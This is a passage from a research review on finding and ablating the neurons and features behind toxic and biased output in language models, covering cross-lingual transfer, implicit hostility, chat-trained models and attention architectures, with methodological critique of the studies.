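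This is good evidence that neurons found in English can influence toxic output in other languages, but weaker evidence that they normally cause it. Activations in mGPT barely go below zero, so subtracting a large amount reverses the value vectors and makes the neurons suppress toxic words. Zeroing the 36 neurons, with 36 matched neurons as a control, would better test their normal contribution.

Some details also call for caution. The probe's accuracy was 94.3%, but about 90% of the comments were non-toxic, so labelling every comment non-toxic would have scored almost as well. One of the four value vectors that Li, Yong and Bach print as examples mostly promotes words for women and girls, so suppressing it may remove mentions of them as well as abuse. Most of the test prompts in other languages are translations of the English prompts used to pick out the 36 neurons, so they aren't a fully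 independent test.

English preference training reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data. Li, Yong and Bach measured how accurately 200 prompts could be matched with their English translations using the model's internal vectors. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. A plausible reason is that a neuron associated with toxic English will respond to a Korean insult only if the model represents the two languages similarly.

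The researchers studied the neurons mainly in mGPT, covered only languages that Perspective API supports, and didn't measure how much culture-specific toxicity fell. They searched for the neurons only in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate search in Korean would have found the same 36 neurons or mostly different ones.

#### Later work

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents sparse autoencoders for the Qwen models, comes closer to a full comparison. Its authors searched 13 languages separately, using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts for each, and ranked features by

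share of toxic texts that activate the feature − share of clean texts that activate it

The Jaccard index between the top ten features of each pair of languages was highest in the middle layers and between European languages. Two languages that shared five of their top ten features would have an index of 0.33.

Features found in English also worked as toxicity detectors in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. With a tenth of the texts, the best detectors were about 99% as accurate as with the full set, though the search may have picked different features, since several may detect toxicity equally well. These tests measured only whether the features detect toxic text, not whether they help produce it.

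Other recent papers study related behaviours across languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that neurons shared with English support refusals in other languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for neurons behind stereotyped answers in three chat-trained models. They compared the top 500 neurons for each of four languages and found that pairs of languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of them. The largest overlap was between English and Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B, which shared 153 neurons, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance.

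Gamboa and colleagues take the low figures for Filipino as a sign that models represent bias differently in languages with little training data. But their Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexuality, while prompts in the other languages covered more kinds of bias, so the difference may come from the subject matter. It is also hard to judge whether 30.6% is low without knowing how much the results from two halves of the English prompts would overlap.

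*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety methods often work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. The results from mGPT and Qwen fit this pattern, since transfer occurred but was uneven. No study yet seems to have searched for toxic neurons separately in several languages and then ablated each list in every language. If the English list reduced toxicity in Korean as much as the Korean list did, the two languages would share the components that matter for toxicity.

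### From profanity to polite hostility

Because so many searches rely on swearwords, a developer would want to know whether the components they find also produce contempt without swearing.

No study appears to have located components with profanity-heavy prompts and then tested them on implicit hate. The indirect evidence is mixed. Waldis and colleagues found information about sexually explicit text and about attacks on identity in different layers, which suggests that models process the two at least partly separately. Gamboa and colleagues found that different kinds of bias, such as bias about age and about disability, often share neurons, with the overlap between two kinds ranging from 11.4% to 80.8%. They studied only stereotypes, so the result doesn't show whether stereotypes and swearing share neurons.

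Their ablations are informative about one kind of hostility that needs no offensive words. They asked questions about two people when the text didn't contain the answer, and calculated

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

where accuracy is the share of questions that the model correctly answers with "unknown", and b is the share of stereotyped choices among its other answers. Zeroing the bias neurons lowered the score by 85% in Llama, 22% in Gemma and 26% in Olmo.

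Llama's reduction in bias is larger than Olmo's but less convincing, because it could partly reflect damage to the model. A model that guesses between the two people at random has a b of 0.5 and a bias score of zero, so a damaged model can appear unbiased. Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 53.5% to 43.2% after the ablation, while Olmo's fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

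To test for transfer, a researcher could ablate neurons found with swearword prompts and then run the model on the RTP-LX prompts that de Wynter and colleagues wrote without profanity. Scoring the output would be difficult. A list of common toxic words and phrases matched only about 24% of the toxic prompts in RTP-LX, and an even smaller share of those written without profanity. Language models aren't reliable judges either. The ten that de Wynter and colleagues tested recognised insults, violence and sexual content fairly well but often missed bias and microaggressions.

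One way round this is to use pairs of sentences that people have already labelled and measure the model's preference between them:

preference = log P(hostile sentence) − log P(harmless sentence)

If an ablation lowers this preference by 2.0 for pairs with swearing and by 0.1 for politely worded pairs, the neurons would matter mostly for swearing. The test needs no classifier for the output, but it measures the probability the model assigns to particular sentences, which may not match what it writes freely.

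### Chat-trained models

Chat-trained models don't always continue the unfinished sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, and their training has usually discouraged insults. The prompts may therefore produce too little toxic text to locate the parts of the model responsible for it.

Suppose a base model writes something toxic after 540 of the 1,199 challenge prompts, and its chat version after only 12. If an ablation halves both numbers, the drop from 540 to 270 is unmistakable, but the drop from 12 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

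To get more toxic text from chat models, some researchers tell the model to continue the sentence, as *Raising the Bar* did, or to behave unpleasantly, as Suau and colleagues did with a chat version of Falcon-7B. Gamboa and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank prompts to find neurons and multiple-choice questions to test them, so their models didn't have to write anything offensive. Prompts can also come from collections of adversarial requests such as WildJailbreak, which *Qwen-Scope* uses for safety training. But these requests test whether a model will help with something harmful, which it can do in polite language.

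Each method changes which components the search finds. A model told to play an unpleasant character may rely on components for following instructions or playing a role, and these could be irrelevant when it insults someone without being told to. The choice of instruction also matters, since damping neurons in the Falcon chat model worked much better against one instruction than another.

Giving instructions only to the chat model also makes it hard to compare that model with its base model. A researcher can compare them more fairly by giving both the same text without chat formatting and measuring the probability of a fixed toxic continuation. This works even if the chat model would never write that continuation. Because chat models are normally used with chat formatting, the researcher should then repeat the search with it.

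Chat training adjusts a model's existing weights, so neuron 770 in layer 19 is still recognisably the same neuron afterwards. A list of toxic neurons found in the base model can therefore be compared directly with a list found in its chat version. No study appears to have searched both models separately and reported the overlap. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues followed neurons through preference training, but they chose those neurons in advance.

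### Different architectures

Neuron numbers don't correspond across unrelated models, but a researcher can still compare the relative depth of the components, the words they promote, and how many of them it takes to produce most of the effect.

The best type of component to change may differ between models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* reports that subtracting a toxic direction at the inputs to attention blocks reduced toxicity the most in GPT-2, by about 2.2 times as much as changing selected heads. The same change had almost no effect in LLaMA-3-8B, where the outputs of MLP blocks were the best target.

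The design of the attention heads might explain some differences between models. In older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors it uses to find and copy information. In many newer models, several heads share keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, and counted how many heads had to be removed before performance on a task fell by 80%.

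| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right person | 2 | 1 |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 50 | 1 |

The most important heads in Qwen also stayed the same when the set of facts changed, but those in the two larger Pythia models shifted. If the same pattern held for toxicity, a list of toxic heads found with one prompt set would be more likely to apply to another in models with grouped-query attention.

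But Venkatesh didn't test toxicity, and the comparison has other problems. The two model families had different training data and received the factual questions in different formats. Removing one shared set of values also affects every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B that can be six of a layer's 12 heads, so a single removal does more damage than in Pythia. For both names and facts, the decisive heads in the two larger Qwen models were in the first layer, where damage affects every later layer. The control removed a random head from a middle layer, so it doesn't rule out that removing any first-layer head would have a similar effect.

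Grouped-query attention doesn't guarantee a short list of heads for toxicity either, since LLaMA-3.3-70B uses it and many of its heads share the toxic signal. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, researchers would need to run the same toxicity search on two models trained on the same text, one with shared keys and values and one without.
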